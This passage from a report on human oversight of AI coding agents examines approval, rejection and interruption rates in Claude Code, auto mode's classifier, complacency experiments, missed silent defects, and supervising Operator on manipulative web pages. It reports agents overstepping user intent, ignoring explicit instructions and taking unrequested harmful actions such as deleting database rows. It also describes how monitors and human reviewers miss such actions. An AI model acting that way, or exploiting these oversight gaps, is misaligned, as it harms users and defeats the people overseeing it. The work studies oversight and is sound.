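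*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes a "plan everything" command that operators rarely used, even though it produced plans with close to the greatest possible number of observations. Operators had to explain and defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers, and a plan that the software had built all at once was too hard to understand in the time available. These plans also often neglected preferences that nobody had been able to put into the model.

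Instead, operators usually selected a few requests, had MAPGEN fit them into the plan so far, and then selected a few more. They could also suggest a rough time for a single activity. When they dragged an activity to a new time, the software kept it within the permitted range and moved anything that depended on it. MAPGEN also tried to change the existing plan as little as possible, an approach that would have saved the AtomicOrchid responders a lot of walking.

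Most of this human input complements the plan, so a log of overrides would miss nearly all of it. Counting every day without the "plan everything" command as a rejection would make the operators seem to distrust a program they relied on daily.

Repeating the piecemeal command led to much the same result as planning everything at once, so the operators probably didn't gain many extra observations. But they understood the plan, and it was complete enough to use at almost any moment. As they went, they could also apply preferences that they couldn't enter into MAPGEN. For example, scientists could specify that three images of the atmosphere must be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but not that they would like them as far apart as possible.

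MAPGEN was weakest when it couldn't do what the operator asked. Its explanation was a list of conflicting constraints, which could run to hundreds of items, and only the developers ever used these lists during planning. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to make them about ten times shorter. They also extended the program's constraint editor so that scientists could enter timing preferences directly. Until then, operators had supplied these by hand. The rover teams were still using MAPGEN more than two years into the mission. Bresina (2007) reports in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the planning system for the next Mars rover.

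## How often do people approve, reject and interrupt AI agents?

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approved 97% of the actions it asked permission to take but rejected 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They interrupted it in roughly 5% to 9% of turns. In public logs of the same agent, 46% of developers' messages corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

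Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting the agent with more work. It also publishes percentages without the logs behind them. Outside researchers have published logs that can be used to check a few of the company's figures.

### What happens during one request

Suppose Ruth asks Claude Code to build a web page where residents can report flooding. The agent reads existing files, writes code and runs tests. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Ruth sees a permission prompt for each of these actions, so she is in the loop for them, but the agent can read files in its working folders without asking.

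Ruth can also have the agent study the existing code and present a written plan for the whole job, which she accepts or rejects before it changes anything. Or she can let the agent act without asking, which puts her on the loop. She can interrupt it in every mode.

A turn starts when the agent begins work on Ruth's message. It ends when the agent finishes or asks her something, or when she interrupts. One turn can contain dozens of actions and several prompts, so a rejection rate of 3% of prompts can't be compared directly with an interruption rate of 5% of turns.

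### Approving single actions

The 97% approval rate dates from August 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%, so the share of prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the fall. The new models it released in between may have attempted fewer objectionable actions. The people answering may also have changed, because from March users tired of prompts could switch to a new automatic mode and stop seeing them.

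Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve requests without reading them. That may be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, provides better evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of practitioners, reports that 31.8% check which file a request names and 25.2% look mainly at the command or title.

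A person who approves an agent's commands with little scrutiny may still review the resulting code strictly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes between a developer's judgment of the code an agent writes and of the actions it takes while writing it. Little research has examined whether people who are careful with one are also careful with the other.

### Permission given in advance

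Agents take many actions without asking because the user has already approved all actions of that kind. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python script can do almost anything. If these are all shares of active users, nearly everyone with a rule had one this broad. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

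Users also have ways to avoid prompts besides rules. About 62% had either used a mode that skips the checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a team can also share its permission settings along with its code, so one person's decision can cover colleagues who never saw the prompt.

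These rules let the agent do more without asking, whereas Ruth's ban on the underpass in the flood example limited what the planner could do. They also distort the approval rate in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose Ruth sees 100 prompts and rejects three, an approval rate of 97%. If she tells the agent to stop asking about a harmless command that accounts for 80 of the prompts, next time she sees 20, still rejects three, and her approval rate falls to 85%. If she instead allows all Python scripts, and the three bad requests are Python scripts, her approval rate rises to 100% because she never sees them.

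### Interruptions rise with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users. The Decoder, a technology news site, said that experienced users don't intervene much more often. That is fair in absolute terms, since the increase is about four interruptions per 100 turns, but the rate nearly doubled.

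Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. Newcomers approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anyone becoming more or less critical. If a turn contains three prompts and Ruth rejects 3% of prompts, about 9% of her turns will contain a rejection. If she turns off the prompts and raises the same objections by interrupting, she will interrupt about 9% of turns. (Anthropic doesn't publish the number of prompts per turn, so three is a guess.)

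But the figures don't show that the same people do both. Experienced users still approved at least some actions by hand in more than half of their sessions, and the extra interruptions could have come from those sessions. The experienced group is also unusual, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and reaching 750 sessions by February took about five a day. People who found the agent frustrating may have given up long before that. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase in automatic approval comes from people finding the setting.

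The reasons for interrupting are more varied than "something went wrong". From a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude, the language model behind the agent, identified the common ones:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
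| To change the requirements | 5% |

The remaining third had less common reasons. If the mix of reasons is the same for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

Many turns are also too short to interrupt, which lowers the interruption rate. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though by January the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

At Anthropic, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rising interruption rate, which compares new users with experienced ones and counts interruptions per turn. A better agent would give people fewer reasons to step in, which could explain the fall. The fall could also mean that employees watched less closely, although the higher success rate makes that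 less worrying.

Anthropic knows less about agents that its customers build themselves. It examined 998,481 separate actions by such agents and estimated that 73% had some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these judgments and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. "Involvement" is also a much broader category than approving or rejecting actions.

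### What public logs show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who use a tool that saves their conversations with coding agents alongside their public code. By September 2026 the collection held more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent actions. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the rates of interruption, correction and clarification below come only from those sessions.

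Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent had written, and it changed little between January and September. The overall rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users and about half its figure for experienced ones.

The gap may be due to differences between the people studied. The collection covers 589 users, all willing to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code drew on about 235,000 people. Some failed sessions are also missing from the public logs, because a session is saved only if the user keeps some of the work. Baumann and colleagues found that users had often interrupted and left in the sessions with the lowest success ratings, so the true interruption rate for these 589 people is probably somewhat higher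 than the recorded rate.

Users were much more likely to wait for the agent to finish and then object. Baumann and colleagues call this pushback and found it in 45.7% of messages. It includes corrections ("the API uses POST not GET"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it's still crashing"). Pushback and interruptions together account for half of all messages.

A small language model sorted the messages, and it was not very accurate. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind. If all its mistakes ran in the same direction, the true share of pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%, though in practice some will cancel out. The definition is also broad, since "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the agent did exactly what the user first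 asked for.

Developers also overruled agents silently, by not using their code. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a saved version of the project. Developers deleted about 30% before saving, and most of the rest was code that the agent had rewritten. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 had not come back in another form. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code that developers kept, 65% of its lines survived. Baumann and colleagues point out that this higher share could mean better code or less scrutiny.

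In the first release of the data, in April, 44.3% of agents' code survived. Since then, agents may have improved, the collection has grown from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code has fallen from 85% to 69%, so the increase in survival doesn't show that people now judge the same agent less strictly.

### How often does the agent ask?

Unlike the AtomicOrchid planner, an AI agent can ask its supervisor for missing information. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get a password or other access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

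Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. This is the opposite of Anthropic's result, and they call the difference surprising. Part of the difference may come from how questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a special tool that shows the user a question with options, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and decide why each turn had stopped, using categories broad enough to include gathering test results. The type of task also matters. In the public logs, agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted new or changed code, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test.

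Other researchers can repeat the counts from the public logs, so those logs are the safer source on this point until someone applies both definitions to the same sessions. They give little support for relying on the agent to raise its own doubts.

### One set of sessions, two very different rates

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between a developer and an agent, counting only those where the developer objected in the conversation. They found 16,118 breakdowns. The rate was 13.2 per 100 user messages for agents built into code editors and 5.1 for agents on the command line.

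The command-line figure is only about a ninth of the pushback rate in SWE-chat, although SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the roughly 8,400 command-line sessions. Because so many of the sessions are the same, the gap comes from how the researchers counted rather than from how the programmers behaved. Tang and colleagues count a disagreement that runs over several messages as one breakdown. Their software looked for a clear conflict, backed by quotations, with what the developer had asked for or intended. A second check then removed almost half the candidates, but it explains only part of the gap, because without it the command-line rate would still be below 10 per 100.

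The 46% figure, which has a wide margin of error, is the better estimate of how much of a developer's typing goes into steering. The 5% to 13% range is better for estimating how often the agent does something the developer clearly didn't want, though it misses every error that a developer fixed without comment.

The most common breakdown, at 38%, was the agent violating an explicit instruction, for example by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. In 90.5% of cases the only harm was lost effort and trust. Of the breakdowns whose ending appeared in the conversation, 91.5% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.5% with the developer taking over, and 3.0% with the agent correcting itself.

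The 91.5% is less alarming than it looks because a mistake enters the data only if the developer objected to it, so mistakes that the agent noticed and fixed before anyone commented would mostly be left out. The conversations also showed how the breakdown ended in only 9.3% of cases. The 5.5% is probably too low, because it counts only takeovers that the developer announced in the chat, and most people who fix a line of code by hand don't tell the agent.

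### Fitting the records to the four acts

None of these researchers set out to count checks, reinforcements, complements and overrides. Their measures fit those acts only roughly:

| What the record counts | Share | Closest act |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved (Anthropic, August) | 97% of prompts | Reinforcing, but compulsory |
| Prompts rejected (Anthropic, August) | 3% of prompts | Overriding |
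| Plans rejected (Anthropic, August) | 39% of plans | Overriding or complementing |
| Interruptions (Anthropic, February) | 5% to 9% of turns | Overriding, complementing or neither |
| Interruptions (Baumann and colleagues) | 4.5% of turns | Overriding, complementing or neither |
| Pushback (Baumann and colleagues) | 46% of messages | Mostly overriding, some complementing |
| Agent's code that developers deleted (Baumann and colleagues) | 30% of lines | Overriding |

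Agent logs don't record checks, which outnumbered the other three acts in the on-the-loop AtomicOrchid trial. If Ruth approves an action, the log shows that she clicked, but not whether she read the prompt, opened a changed file or watched the commands scroll past.

Reinforcement also means something different with AI agents. The AtomicOrchid commander chose to repeat the planner's instructions, whereas Ruth approves a prompt because the agent can't continue until she does. The 97% therefore resembles headquarters' approvals in the in-the-loop trial, where 76% of the planner's own assignments went through unedited. The comparison is loose, because each of those assignments occupied two people for several minutes, while a prompt may cover a command that takes a second.

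Most complements are among the messages that Baumann and colleagues did not count as pushback. Their instructions to the labelling model give "good, also add unit tests", a clear complement, as an example of moving the work forward normally. They count supplying context that the agent lacked as a correction, although it may not contradict anything in the agent's plan. Researchers could use the logs to count complements properly, but they would need different labels.

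### Why people send back plans

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people scrutinise plans and not prompts. That may be true, but the gap would exist even if they scrutinised both equally, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions and rejects any plan that contains one of them. They will then reject 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39), and a plan for a new web page could easily contain that many. At AtomicOrchid's headquarters, too, HQ1 discarded a plan of three assignments because of an objection to one.

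A plan is also easier to judge than a permission prompt, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent will do and why. A prompt may show a line of shell commands whose purpose depends on the previous ten lines. Objecting to a plan wastes the least work, since the agent has not yet written any code that it would have to undo. The people who see plans may be more demanding to begin with, because many of them chose a mode in which the agent plans before it acts.

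People who review plans carefully and reject bad ones could also have good reason to approve the resulting actions quickly. If a supervisor has spent ten minutes arguing about which database to use, she doesn't need to think long about a request to create a table in it. A study could test this by comparing approval rates for actions that follow from an accepted plan with rates for actions that don't.

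The public logs allow a rough check of the 39%. Baumann and colleagues found that handing over a finished plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although such handovers make up only 0.1% of all actions. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of messages as of sessions, its users sent about 158,000 messages and interrupted about 7,100 turns. About 1,040 of those interruptions then came right after one of the 2,966 plan handovers in the logs, so users stopped the agent at about 35% of handovers. This estimate uses rounded figures and assumes that interruptions of other agents follow the same pattern, but it is close to Anthropic's number and comes from different people. It also suggests that some of the "interruptions" in the logs are really plan rejections.

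Whether a rejected plan is an override depends on what the user says next. Suppose the agent proposes to build a form, store the reports in a new database and email the duty officer. Ruth could reply in several ways:

- "Ask for a phone number too." This complements the plan.
- "Use the council's existing database." This overrides one step and leaves the others alone.
- "How will you stop fake reports?" This is a question, and the plan may or may not change.

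If Ruth has to decline the plan to reply, the log records all of these as rejections. If she accepts the plan and adds the phone number in her next message, the log records an approval. The 39% is therefore an upper limit on how often users overrode plans at this point. At least some of these rejections must be the ordinary criticism that Ferguson and colleagues expected in joint planning.

A researcher could distinguish additions from overrides by comparing each rejected plan with the one that replaced it. The user added to the plan if the replacement keeps every original step and includes new ones, and overrode it if the replacement removes or changes any steps. This comparison would not show whether the rejected plans were bad.

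### When approval stops being the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. In auto mode, a second language model, called a classifier, allows or blocks the riskier actions, so Claude Code doesn't ask the user about each one. Anthropic says that reading files and editing them inside the project skip this review, while shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go through it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

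Auto mode then became the default on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor, with version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's documentation. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, described this default as already in place on 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would adopt the same default the next week on the same three plans, and that administrators would be notified before the change reached large organisations. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, warned in November that teams that had updated the software might now have looser oversight without anyone having decided on it.

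Anthropic defends the change mainly with its own tests, in which auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure. It was more cautious in March, when it reported that the classifier had let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. It wrote then that someone who had been approving every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The two accounts are consistent if most people were not approving carefully, but approval rates can't establish whether they were.

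Automatic review seems to involve the user only rarely. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find another route, and the software interrupts the user at least once in only about 7% of chats in this mode. (Anthropic's interruption rate instead counts people stopping the software.) Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block, though the user may not have noticed.

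In auto mode, Ruth still answers the agent's questions and decides whether to allow certain dangerous deletions and any action for which she has written a rule requiring the agent to ask. For almost everything else, she has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and the classifier now does most of the approving and rejecting.

This makes usage records from before and after August hard to compare. Until then, a new user who let the agent run freely had changed a setting to do so, and Anthropic could treat the growth from 20% to over 40% of sessions as a sign of increasing trust. A user who lets the agent run freely now may never have opened the settings. Approval rates for prompts are also hard to compare, because the people who still see most prompts chose to keep them and probably read them more carefully than the average user did before.

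## How closely do people watch, and do they catch the mistakes?

People usually look at what an automated system has done, but they miss most mistakes that aren't pointed out to them. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. In a laboratory study from October, 36 programmers fixed 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's code, and they were confident about most of the faulty code they accepted. Researchers had planted the mistakes in both studies.

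### How often should a supervisor look?

A supervisor with several things to watch has to divide her attention between them. In the 1960s, the human-factors researcher John Senders proposed that people should look at each source of information as often as it changes. He took the idea from a theorem in communications engineering. If the fastest part of a signal goes through W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct the signal.

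Suppose Ruth has three things to watch during the flood. At their fastest, the responders can leave their route and return within four minutes, the river can rise and fall within 20 minutes, and the bridge's state can change and change back within two hours. To look twice per cycle, she checks the responders every two minutes, the river every ten minutes and the bridge once an hour, for a total of 37 looks an hour. If each look takes ten seconds, she spends about six minutes of the hour watching.

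If Ruth split the 37 looks evenly, she would look at each of the three about every five minutes. That is far more often than the bridge needs, but Carla could take a wrong turn and come back without Ruth noticing. In theory, Ruth could halve the number of looks if she could also see how fast and in which direction each thing was changing.

The rule does not account for the harm a missed change could do. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes a model by Carbonell that does. In this model, a person looks next at whatever carries the greatest risk, which is the chance that it has crossed a limit since the last look, multiplied by the harm that missing it could do. If a flooded underpass could drown someone, Ruth should look at the river more often than every ten minutes.

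Senders tested the rule on students who watched dials with moving pointers. With four dials and an hour of practice a day for 30 days, they looked 2.44 more times for each extra cycle, close to the 2 the rule requires. With six dials, some with very slow pointers, they looked only 0.61 more times for each extra cycle.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. They looked more often at faster dials, as Senders had predicted, but the difference was smaller than the rule requires. Depending on the layout, they looked at the slowest dial two to four times as often as they should have under the rule, and at the fastest about half as often. They came closest to the rule when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, where looking at them took the least eye movement.

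They also used what they had just seen to decide where to look next, which is sensible but isn't part of the simple rule. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away.

Even so, the students caught only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31%, although they looked at it more often than the theorem requires. The test was strict, because a key press counted only within half a second of the crossing. The theorem guarantees that the looks contain enough information to determine the pointer's position between them, but the observer still has to remember the last few looks and work it out.

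### Steady software and missed faults

People have a reason to watch an automated system less closely, because it usually handles problems by itself. Checking it less than its real error rate warrants is called complacency. Fischer and colleagues suspected that complacency led to some of the quick approvals in AtomicOrchid.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults use a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the software detected a fault, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the odd reading and press a key.

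Some participants used software that caught the same number of faults in every block: 14 of 16 for half of them and 9 of 16 for the other half. The rest used software that alternated between catching 14 and 9 from block to block. With groups of equal size, both kinds of software left the same average number of faults for people to find.

After the fourth block, the participants with alternating software were catching more than 80% of its misses, while those with steady software were still catching few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the software down to simulate a major failure. The steady-software group then caught more faults than before, but never as many as the other group.

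*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. The gap between the groups in how many faults they caught opened after about 20 minutes. The results rule out some simpler explanations for this gap. Both groups had been about equally good at watching the gauges by hand, and the group that caught more faults did not steer or manage fuel significantly worse. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the software's misses very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software was steady.

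People can therefore watch steady software well, but tend not to when they have something else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the wider literature by Parasuraman and Manzey, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If a planner is right nine times out of ten, week after week, Ruth has good reason to spend her time on the radio instead of checking the plan.

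The 1992 experiment found no significant difference between steady software that caught 14 faults and steady software that caught 9. This is weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter, because probably only about six people had the better version, and each had just two missed faults to find in a block.

### When is it reasonable to look less?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the idea of complacent operators. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they write that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A missed fault shows only that the person wasn't looking at the right moment. Someone with three jobs can't watch the gauges all the time, so even a person who divides their attention optimally will miss some faults. On this view, operators are complacent only if they check less often than the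 optimal rate. To find out whether they are, a researcher has to calculate that rate and measure how often they look.

In the 1992 experiment, a missed fault stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges every ten seconds would see all of these faults, and someone who looked every 30 seconds would see a third. A participant who caught a third of them could therefore have been checking the gauges regularly all session. The researchers had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so a participant who rarely looked at the gauges was partly following instructions.

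But the people with alternating software had the same instructions and caught over 80%, with no significant loss on the other two jobs. The others could apparently have looked more often with little harm to their other work. This answers Moray and Inagaki well but not completely, because the researchers inferred how closely people watched from their key presses.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulator of this kind. The best strategy was the same however reliable the software was. By that standard, people with steady, highly reliable software watched inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have grown as they learned to trust the software. They may simply have been learning how often to look.

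The best rate of checking depends on how reliable the software is, since software that never fails needs no checking. The result makes sense when missing a fault is much worse than taking an extra glance, so that even fairly rare faults justify looking as often as the gauges change.

All this makes complacency hard to detect from a log. For example, nobody has calculated how many times the AtomicOrchid commander should have clicked, so 57 clicks could be too few, too many or about right.

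### One dangerous command

A permission prompt settles the question of how often to look, but the user still decides how carefully to read.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a specially prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (14%) refused it. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only six that it allowed.

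About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. That 5% is close to the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. The two groups are different people doing different tasks, but the command seems to have barely stood out after that many prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment measures only one kind of reviewer error, approving dangerous ones. The early and late figures also come from different testers, since each saw just one dangerous command. If the timing of that command wasn't random, people who click through prompts quickly could make up more of the late group, which would make the fall look steeper than it is for any one person.

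The more serious limit is that the testers had nothing of their own at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and approving the command ran nothing harmful. Someone who is paid to finish a coding task has little reason to protect a machine they will never use again. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual. Another limit is that Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

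Some evidence from real work suggests that people let damaging actions through when the work is their own. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic counts deleting rows from a live database as harm of this severity. However, a language model graded the harm, and some of the actions may have run without an approval prompt, under a rule the user had written earlier.

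Reading every prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous, and reading a prompt properly takes ten extra seconds. A user then spends about 14 hours reading for each dangerous command that appears. That is worthwhile if the command would destroy a month's work, but not if repairing the damage would take an afternoon. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, a user who skims could be making a reasonable choice. But a tester who has already read a clearly dangerous command has spent the time, and gains nothing by approving it. We can't tell from the 13.6% how many testers skimmed the command and how many read it without seeing the danger.

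### Looking without evaluating

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tracked in much finer detail what programmers did with an agent's work. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, a fault the built-in tests didn't catch, and in the remaining two it had a fault that made the tests fail and display a comment about the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and the software logged what they did.

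One task was to use a list of charges, refunds and cancellations to work out what each member of an organisation owed. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A member who had paid a charge of 20 and received a refund of 20 should have owed nothing, but the code gave 20. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. The programmer had to think of testing a refund, or notice the fault in the code.

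Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Most of those 28 came through the following steps:

| What the programmer did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
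| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two less directly.) The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they misread evidence that was on the screen.

A log of checks would therefore have recorded extra supervision for 92% of these defects, although participants fixed only 39%. To evaluate an agent's work rather than just look at it, a person needs an idea of what could be wrong, evidence that would be different if it were, and enough understanding to interpret that evidence.

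Participants mostly didn't know when they had failed. They missed 43 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the one they caught. A supervisor's confidence is therefore little evidence that a solution is correct, but it may help to know that they checked it more carefully than usual.

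Eye tracking didn't reliably separate good oversight from bad. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect shifted their gaze less often than those who didn't. But when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's successes and failures, people looked at more places per minute when they succeeded.

Time on task was a better guide to whether participants recognised the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though the longer figure includes time spent on repairs. People can also look idle in an activity log while thinking hard about the code. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it.

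Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people may not learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

Feedback may work better. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but much better at recognising a defect. Practice could explain some of the gain, as could suspicion, since one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Few supervisors at work find out so quickly what they missed.

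People also seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and figures elsewhere in the study imply that people fixed 14 defects after a visible failure, one more than the two groups' total. If the missing fix belongs to the second group, its rate doubles from 9% to 18%. The pattern would fit the complacency experiments, in which people kept watching because the software kept changing, but it needs a larger test.

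The 39% average depends heavily on which six defects the researchers planted. Participants caught the refund error 75% of the time. They noticed only 8% of the time that a timetable program wrongly merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. The gap between confidence and detection is a firmer finding, because average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on every task, no matter how few people found the fault.

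### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Sometimes the difficulty comes from the website the agent is using. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages built to steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as with a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. They made 16 sample sites, each with one such manipulation. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, on the other eight. Participants watched recordings of the agent, letting the video run to approve its actions and skipping ahead to object.

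People avoided the 16 manipulations more often when they supervised the agent (85% on average) than when they worked alone (72%). Tang and colleagues write that supervision did better on 14 of the 16, but their table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Only about 11 people met each manipulation under each condition, so one person can change a result by about nine percentage points.

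The agent was partly responsible for this result. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five best test the supervisor's own judgement. People working alone avoided them 33% of the time, and supervisors avoided them 54% of the time. If the agent behaved in the recordings as it had in the earlier test, supervisors went along with the manipulation nearly half the time even though the agent had asked them to decide.

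Supervisors sometimes avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They often ended a task because the agent had done something they didn't expect, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task counted as avoiding the manipulation, so caution improved their results. In ordinary use, the same caution would also leave some legitimate tasks unfinished.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. With so few participants, a gap of that size could be chance, but several people said in interviews that they had examined only the product the agent selected or the one tab it opened. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Another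 participant accepted the rubbish bags the agent picked, then went back to the page, thought they might be too small, and decided against them.

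## How much work is oversight, and how many agents can one person supervise?

By the standard formula, a supervisor who spends one minute on each machine and can then leave it alone for nine minutes can handle ten machines. If the machines have to wait for her attention, the number can easily fall to four. Neither figure includes the work that developers do before and after an AI agent runs, such as writing its instructions and reading the code it wrote.

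### The standard estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". They estimate it like this:

number of machines = (time a machine can run alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

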